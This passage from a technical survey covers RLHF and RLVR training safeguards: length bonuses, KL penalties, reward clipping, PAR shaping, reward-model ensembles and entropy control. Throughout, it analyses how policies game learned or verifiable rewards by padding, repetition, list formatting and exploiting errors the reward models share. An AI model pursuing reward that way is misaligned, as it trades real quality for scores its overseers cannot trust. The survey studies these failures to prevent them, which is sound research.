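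The position of the peak mattered at the extremes. Values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4%. At $p=1$, where the reward rises all the way to the length limit, outputs soon approached that limit and many had no ending. At $p=0.1$, outputs kept getting shorter, and accuracy fell after an early rise. Even with the peak in the middle, some responses repeated phrases, possibly because the added length earned more reward.

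This does not contradict the failures above, because the reward favored responses of moderate length over very long ones, much like the target-length reward that Singhal and colleagues used in place of a learned score. The method also requires a model that can already solve the problems, as Xin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Conditions for a safer bonus

Suppose a correct answer earns $g$ more than a wrong one, and the length bonus lies between 0 and $B$. If $B<g$, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. This condition is necessary to keep the policy from exploiting the bonus, but it is not sufficient under GRPO.

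The STILL-3 bonus can make a long wrong answer more likely even when a correct answer in the same group scores higher. For example, a group of eight might contain one correct answer and six wrong ones, all at 10% of the maximum length, plus another wrong answer that runs to the limit. The correct answer scores 1.1, the six short wrong answers score −0.9 each, and the long wrong answer scores 0. The average is −0.54, so the long wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.78 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

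To rule this out, consider the worst case for a group of size $G$: one correct answer, and one wrong answer that alone collects the full bonus. The wrong answer scores $B$ and the average is $(g+B)/G$. The wrong answer stays below average only if

$$B<\frac{g}{G-1}$$

The same limit keeps every correct answer above average in any group with at least one wrong answer. With $g=1$ and groups of eight, the bonus must stay below about 0.14. Zhou and colleagues also used groups of eight, and their bonus could reach 0.7 if the 700-token limit applied.

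No value of $B$ protects a group in which every answer is wrong, because dividing by the spread cancels $B$. The trainer can discard such groups, withhold the bonus from them, or divide by at least 1 as *Chart-RVR* does. Groups in which every answer is correct need the same treatment, or the policy learns to pad its answers to problems it can already solve. Withholding the bonus from all-wrong groups also removes the incentive to think longer about unsolved problems, which some trainers want. If they keep the bonus there, they need the strictest checks on how the policy earns it.

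The bonus should also stop rising well before the token limit, and responses that reach the limit should receive none of it. Both the STILL-3 formula and Xin and colleagues' run with $p=1$ rewarded extra length up to the limit, and in both cases many responses never reached an answer. A fall in the share of responses that finish is a useful warning sign, since it can start before a trainer next measures accuracy.

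The last safeguard is a repetition penalty that subtracts more reward per repeated token than the length bonus adds. For a bonus of 0.001 per token, a penalty of 0.05 is more than enough. Someone should still read samples of the longest responses, because the penalty misses filler that never repeats exactly.

These limits are harder to apply to a learned reward because there is no fixed gap $g$ between right and wrong. The score may also already favor length, and a bonus would then make that bias worse. A bonus makes more sense when the score falls with length among responses to the same prompt, as it did for the harmlessness model that Singhal and colleagues tested. If the score drops by $b$ per token, a bonus of $b$ per token cancels the trend, but only over the range of lengths where the trainer measured it. Capping the bonus at the top of that range avoids rewarding extra length where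 nobody has checked the score.

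## KL penalties, bounded rewards and reward model ensembles

Length penalties and most debiased reward models correct a fault that the trainer has already identified. KL penalties, bounded rewards and reward model ensembles limit how much the policy can gain from errors in the score, including errors that nobody has found. However, they can also hold back improvements that the score measures correctly.

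### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt, a trainer who uses a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

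with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

If one response scores higher than another by some gap, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first against the second by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. In the egg example, the learned scores were 2.30 for the good short answer, 2.80 for the padded one and 1.83 for the bare number. Suppose the reference model gives these answers 50%, 2% and 48% of the time.

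| $\beta$ | Short answer | Padded | Bare number | KL | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0 | 2.08 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 60% | 4% | 36% | 0.03 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 7% | 25% | 0.13 | 2.22 | 1.91 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 31% | 6% | 0.87 | 2.43 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 85% | 0.1% | 3.02 | 2.73 | 1.57 |

As the KL coefficient $\beta$ falls, the learned score keeps rising. True quality rises slightly as the policy stops answering with just a number, then drops as padded answers come to dominate.

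A reward bias of 0.005 per token multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{0.005/\beta}$ for each extra token, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. At Singhal and colleagues' usual coefficient of 0.04, making an answer 100 tokens longer but otherwise equal multiplies its odds by about 270,000. At three times that coefficient, the factor is about 65.

The formula also shows that the optimum for any flawed score is the optimum for true quality, reweighted by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ squares that factor. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting loss of quality exactly and conclude that it grows exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$.

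They also work out the case where scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy raises the average learned score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gain from 1 to 2 but quadruples the KL from 0.5 to 2. The gain thus grows only with the square root of the KL.

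On summaries and safety prompts, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all earned much less reward than the theoretical optimum at the same KL. Best-of-N sampling came close, but at the high end it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

### Over-optimization with a simulated human

Measuring over-optimization properly takes a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

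With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two simple curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148.

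Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, so a safe KL for one method gives little indication of what is safe for the other.

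The researchers then varied the KL penalty, which they had set to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, so its effect resembled early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the learned score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

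Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to other training settings. It is compatible with Singhal and colleagues' length-only runs, where removing the penalty erased most of the gain on one dataset. Singhal and colleagues compared final policies, and an earlier checkpoint from the run without a penalty might have done just as well.

If early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent, early stopping has the advantage of using less compute, because the trainer doesn't need to run a reference model alongside the policy. But the trainer can't use the learned score to find the right checkpoint, because that score keeps rising. Finding it requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or a length-matched comparison, on several saved checkpoints. Choosing $\beta$ well requires the same information.

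### How much drift a reward model can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

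$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit, and the policy risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the results. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and direct reweighting of responses, not reinforcement learning. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, so the formula shows roughly how a KL budget should grow but can't be used to calculate one.

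Over-optimization also appears without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4 win rate. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL but did not relieve over-optimization, and may have made it worse. The policy may still have had other errors to exploit.

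*ODIN* tested these controls on an ordinary reward model with a length bias. A larger $\beta$ prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to the original model and its win scores fell. Reducing PPO's clipping range $\varepsilon$ raised the best win score at a given length by around 2.5 points, a net gain of seven or eight wins over 300 prompts. Reusing older rollouts for more updates tended to produce longer answers, although it might have been expected to slow the policy's drift.

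### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty works on the assumption that large rewards are hard to reach without large drift. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that the assumption can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

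Suppose one response in $t^2$ from the reference model has a reward above $t$. A policy can raise the share of such responses to $10/t$ and leave everything else in proportion. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, whatever the value of $t$:

- With $t=1{,}000$, the policy gives such a response 1% of the time, at a KL of about 0.08.
- With $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it does so once in 100,000 responses, at a KL of about 0.00015.

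The policy can thus gain arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from the reference model. Since nearly all its responses are unchanged, their average quality is no better than the reference model's. No KL coefficient $\beta$ is large enough to prevent this, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model is infinite for every $\beta$, which also leaves the formula for the optimal policy undefined.

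The same strategy fails when the error is light-tailed, such as a normally distributed one, because extreme rewards are so rare under the reference model that making them more common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold in the egg example, where padding raises the error and lowers quality.

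The paper tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. Both models' scores on text written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores on random tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models are probably safe from this failure. The theorems show only that bad policies with high reward exist, and training might not find them.

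A bounded reward prevents this failure because no response can earn an extreme score. Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are already bounded, but a policy can still hack them in other ways.

### Clipping and bounding a learned reward

The simplest way to bound a learned reward is to clip it to the range from $-c$ to $c$ before subtracting the KL penalty. A policy then gains nothing from pushing a score above $c$, but the reward also can't distinguish between good answers that score above $c$. In *ODIN*'s experiments, some values of $c$ worked better than no clipping, while a tight limit such as $c=1$ could keep the policy from learning. Clipping also left $\beta$ with little effect and made the best value of $\varepsilon$ harder to find, so *ODIN* concludes that clipping needs careful tuning.

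Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that levels off gradually. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), scores a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt and computes

$$R=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer. Increasing the lead from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.23, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the reward by only 0.011. Li and colleagues used the same transformation to keep learned rewards positive for their length discount.

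Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 then compared responses from before and after this training.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Ordinary learned reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
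| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training against ODIN's reward model, which was designed to ignore length, produced the longest outputs of all. Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose along with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling did better in another experiment, and lowering it helped further.

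The win rates near zero mean that training destroyed the policy, so the comparison is with a very weak baseline. All the runs in the table used a KL coefficient of 0.005. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the same coefficient is at least four times as strong relative to changes in the learned score, and 57 times as strong at a lead of 4. Part of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a tighter effective KL penalty. In Fu and colleagues' runs with an unshaped reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned score and improved the win rate, which is consistent with this explanation.

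In further tests on Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary PPO eventually failed on two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, while PPO with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did well with or without PAR. PAR helped less under GRPO, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no value function that extreme rewards could destabilize.

PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that it keeps quality high for longer, which leaves more time to stop training. Fu and colleagues found that quality was still high when the shaped reward leveled off, and they suggest stopping there. This rule needs no extra evaluation, but they tested it only on dialogue data.

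The sigmoid also never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. If the short egg answer is the reference, it scores 0.50 and the padded one still scores higher, at 0.62.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and looks for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

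$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{uncertain}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

This example uses five invented scores for a padded answer and a short one, with $\lambda=0.5$. In the last row, every model overrates the padded answer by a further 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
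| Short | 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Padded, one model badly wrong | 3.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Padded, plus a shared bias | 3.5, 1.5, 1.7, 1.4, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.70 |

The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules correct an error that only one reward model makes. A bias toward length that all five models share raises their scores equally and leaves the variance unchanged, so the padded answer wins under every rule.

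Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimization when labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the two conservative rules alone only reduced over-optimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With one reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent over-optimization, and performance suffered significantly. This is good evidence for combining the conservative rules with a KL penalty, at least when the reward models' errors come from random noise.

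Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less encouraging. They used human preference data to compare ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs. Reward models with nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons often disagreed about a trained policy's outputs, especially if their pretraining differed.

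That extra disagreement made the ensemble more useful. When the largest models picked the best of several Reddit summaries, the win rate over the original policy was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But separate pretraining is expensive, and even those ensembles did not stop several exploits that all the members rewarded:

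- The ensemble doubled the length of Reddit summaries. It also doubled the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post.
- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for text like their training data and poorly for text far from it. Once a policy writes summaries much longer than any in the comparisons, all the members may extrapolate from the same slight preference.

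Adding more members to an ensemble does not remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy for the average reward model. If that average model favors length, so does the policy. A trainer can check for a shared length bias by correlating each member's scores with response length within prompts, and should debias the members if the correlations all have the same sign.

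An ensemble needs less compute if it puts several scoring heads on a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads led to gold scores similar to those with three separate models. Because the heads use the same internal features, they are probably at least as likely to share a bias as separate models are.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

Many projects that train with verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among them. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers found that the penalty could significantly limit growth in response length. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

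The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides the clearest case against a fixed penalty. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in stages, using the original model as the reference throughout. In the second stage, a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the policy back toward the reference until its KL was close to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving, so the team dropped the penalty.

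*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, omitted the KL penalty because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

In the STILL-3 project, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with no KL penalty, with a fixed coefficient of 0.001, and with a coefficient that decreased from 0.001 to zero during training. The decreasing coefficient gave the best accuracy. They explain that the penalty helps prevent training from crashing early on but limits improvement later. This was a single comparison on one model, but the Skywork result also suggests that a fixed penalty does the most harm late in training.

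*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by domain. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. The usual estimate of the KL divergence is biased when rollouts come from a slightly older policy, so they corrected it by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

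Dropping the KL penalty is riskier when the reward is sparse or ambiguous. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate software through its visual interface, with rewards that are only partly verifiable. Entropy fell sharply without the penalty, and scores on recorded tasks predicted success in live use better with a small one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end and there was no penalty. The penalty in that experiment measured drift from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, not from a fixed reference model.

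*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar idea, resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. This lets a strong penalty limit each stage of training without stopping progress, and it avoids the problem Skywork's developers ran into.

But resets do not limit total drift. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from normalization. After $k$ stages with the same reward, the policy is

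$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference model and a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ten stages at $\beta=1$ would take the egg policy to the last row of the first table, where 85% of its answers are padded. A trainer who resets the reference model under a learned reward should therefore keep measuring KL from the original model and decide when to stop on that basis.

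## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep outputs varied

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so trainers who drop the penalty also lose the bonus. Nothing in the reward then stops the policy from settling on a few responses, and its entropy usually falls fast in training with verifiable rewards. Researchers could add a separate entropy bonus, but a plain one is hard to set in language models, so they have mostly changed the policy update instead.

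### How collapse locks in an exploit

Reward maximization pushes a policy toward its single top-scoring response. Sampling speeds this up because a response gets credit only when it appears in a rollout, so responses the policy gives often are credited more often than equally good ones it rarely or never samples.

If an exploit makes up 90% of the policy's responses to a prompt, a group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of including at least one response of another kind. That chance falls to 7.7% when the exploit's share is 99%, and to 0.8% when it is 99.9%. When all eight rollouts use the same exploit and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Correcting the reward at that point hardly changes the policy, because the policy so rarely produces anything better to reinforce.

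Keeping outputs varied preserves alternatives to an exploit but does not raise their reward. If the exploit has the highest reward, a policy that explores more may find it sooner.

Verma saw entropy collapse in a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained with a reward calculated by a program. Average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Rollouts for the same question became alike, rewards within groups stopped differing, and learning stalled, although the run never crashed.

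### What the average measures

Trainers usually log the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all tokens in a batch of rollouts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy of about 0.366 for the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, equal to that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 88% and 12%. After ordinary GRPO with a verifiable reward, the entropy was 0.018, equivalent to probabilities of about 99.7% and 0.3%.

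Lower entropy coincided with less varied responses and overconfidence in these runs. GRPO raised the probabilities the model assigned to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and narrowed the gap between them.

Average entropy per token is a poor guide to where the variety is. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given the preceding ones, and only a minority involve real choices, such as the first word of a new line of reasoning. An average of 0.2 could come from useful exploration, where one token in five is an open choice with an entropy of 1, or from slight noise on every token, which is not useful exploration.

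### Why a plain bonus is fragile in language

A plain bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the expected reward. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the best policy follows from the earlier formula for a KL penalty, with a uniform reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

An entropy bonus gives every possible output the same starting weight, however absurd. This does little harm when there are only a handful of actions, as in many video games. It can do more harm in a language model, which chooses among a vast number of tokens, nearly all of them wrong in any given context.

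Consider a single choice among 100,000 tokens. Ten are sensible and earn a reward of 1, and the other 99,990 earn 0. The nonsense tokens' share of the probability is

$$\frac{99{,}990}{99{,}990+10\,e^{1/\alpha}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Weight of a sensible token relative to a nonsense one | Probability of nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.002% |

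A fourfold increase is enough to turn a seemingly harmless coefficient into a ruinous one. Even at the lower setting, where each token has a 0.002% chance of being nonsense, about 2% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one nonsense token, compared with about 95% at $\alpha=1/15$.

In practice, training starts from a language model that gives nonsense almost no probability, and it stops long before reaching this optimum, but the formula still shows the direction in which the bonus pushes the model. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) likewise attributes the weak results of entropy bonuses to the enormous space of responses and the scarcity of good ones.

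A KL penalty avoids this problem because, as the first section showed, it combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on text that is unlikely under the reference model. With a coefficient of $\beta$, the second term is $13.8\beta$ for a token with a reference probability of one in a million and $2.3\beta$ for one with a probability of 10%. If the reference model gives the nonsense tokens a combined probability of 0.01%, and they score lower than the sensible tokens, the optimal policy gives them at most 0.01% whatever the value of $\beta$. However, the KL penalty also discourages good responses that the reference model rarely writes.

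### Trials of the plain bonus

In the STILL-3 project, which used verifiable rewards, Chen and colleagues found no satisfactory coefficient for the entropy bonus. A large one destabilized the model, and a small one only slightly slowed the fall in entropy.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the company Mistral, describes an entropy bonus that failed in opposite ways on two datasets with the same coefficient. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on mathematics, entropy fell despite the bonus. When the training data also included coding problems, entropy rose far too much. Mistral instead raised PPO's upper clipping limit, which kept entropy up on the first dataset and let it fall on the second.

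Verma tried the bonus in two versions of the search agent and saw entropy either collapse or explode, depending on the coefficient. Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting, because its strength is fixed while the pressure toward collapse changes during training.

In GRPO, the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus shifts with the share of groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. The advantages in these groups are zero but the entropy bonus still applies, so nothing opposes it on those prompts. The share of such groups depends on the dataset and changes as the policy improves. Several projects discard these groups for other reasons, and doing so should also make an entropy bonus easier to control.

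Verma's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Jin and colleagues used fixed coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002, and both left the model with more entropy and less overconfidence than ordinary GRPO. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks of 44.5% with a fixed bonus and 44.2% without, which is not a meaningful difference. When the researchers removed nearly all clipping, the bonus drove entropy up rapidly and out of control, yet accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO under the same conditions. That is the best result for a plain bonus in any of these trials.

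### Which updates lower entropy

Raising a token's probability can either lower or raise entropy. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, raising the first token to 85% lowers entropy to 0.53, while raising one of the others to 15% increases it to 0.72.

Hao and colleagues derive a general rule. For a token with probability $\pi$ in a context with entropy $H$, the effect of an update has the sign of the advantage times

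$$\delta=-\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)$$

This is negative if the token is more likely than $e^{-H}$, or 53% in the example. There are four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The policy samples likely tokens most of the time, so updates usually fall in the left column. If successful responses also consist mostly of tokens the policy already favors, the decreases in entropy outweigh the increases. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) expresses this as a covariance. Entropy drops when a token's log-probability and its advantage tend to be high together.

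Hao and colleagues agree on the direction but consider the covariance too crude to predict individual changes in entropy. Across three models, their formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with at most 0.08 for the covariance.

### Disagreement about the cause

Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. In their runs, training on those tokens alone reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on tokens with negative advantages raised it to 0.88. Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the same pattern.

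*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes much of the loss of entropy to clipping. Removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy, and removing the lower limit reduced it. The paper also says that true rewards lower entropy by suppressing incorrect lines of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the high entropy of the runs that used only negative advantages. Suppressing unlikely tokens lowers entropy, but in those runs the increase from suppressing likely tokens was larger.

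Clipping causes at most part of the drop in entropy. In Jin and colleagues' setup, entropy ended at 0.067 without any clipping, above the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO but still far below the starting value.

A third explanation for the loss of variety doesn't depend on differences in reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that each update contains random noise from sampling. If a policy chooses between two equally good answers with even odds, a chance imbalance in one batch might move it to 60–40 in either direction. The average move is zero, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Over many steps, this noise makes the policy drift toward one of the answers.

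Their theorem shows that expected entropy falls under such noise, provided entropy is a concave function along each update. It applies even when every response receives a reward of −1, and they observed occasional sharp drops in entropy in an experiment of that kind. This is compatible with the high entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs, where the negative advantages came from real failures and pushed the policy in a consistent direction.

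The explanations are probably all partly right, and they suggest different remedies. If positive advantages are the cause, reweighting tokens should help. If noise matters most, larger batches should help. Huang and colleagues propose a KL penalty that limits drift only among correct responses, which would still let the policy shift probability from wrong answers to right ones.

### Asymmetric clipping

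The upper clipping limit affects rare tokens more than common ones. At the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining once it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy and few of those that would lower it.

DAPO raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, a change known as Clip-Higher. With this change, entropy rose to 0.54 in Jin and colleagues' runs instead of collapsing. Widening the lower limit to 0.28 reduced entropy to 0.016, because it lets training push the probability of rare tokens in wrong answers further down.

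Clip-Higher has no target entropy, so entropy can drift in either direction. In Verma's search agent it only postponed the collapse, and Verma warns that a short test run would have looked like a success. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping limits depend on the token's probability, with wide limits for low-probability tokens and narrow limits for high-probability ones. It also varies the limits on a schedule, one version of which raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second.

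### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. For each token $i$ in a batch, the trainer calculates

$$c_i=\bigl(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\bigr)\bigl(A_i-\bar A\bigr)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. A large $c_i$ usually marks a token that was already likely and also had a high advantage.

Clip-Cov removes a random sample of these tokens from the update. With the original settings, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reproduces, it samples from tokens with $c_i$ between 1 and 5 and removes up to 0.02% of the batch. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest $c_i$ in the update but penalizes them when their probabilities move away from those of the policy that generated the rollouts. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists the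 same 0.02% share for KL-Cov, with a penalty coefficient of 1.

Verma had the most success with Clip-Cov. In a run that also used Clip-Higher, the search agent's entropy oscillated, settled near 0.73 and then declined slowly to about 0.64 by step 750. In another run, Verma reports that Clip-Cov did not prevent a later collapse in response length.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much worse failure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, all rollouts in most groups received the same reward, and no tokens met the covariance condition, so neither the reward nor Clip-Cov could restore the policy.

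It is also unclear how much it helps to choose tokens by covariance. Jin and colleagues instead dropped a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens. Average accuracy was almost the same as with Clip-Cov, although entropy was lower.

### Reweighting and adaptive targets

Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the version that performed best, $\lambda$ starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is above a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.05 if entropy is below the target. This weakens the reinforcement of successful responses whenever the policy becomes too certain.

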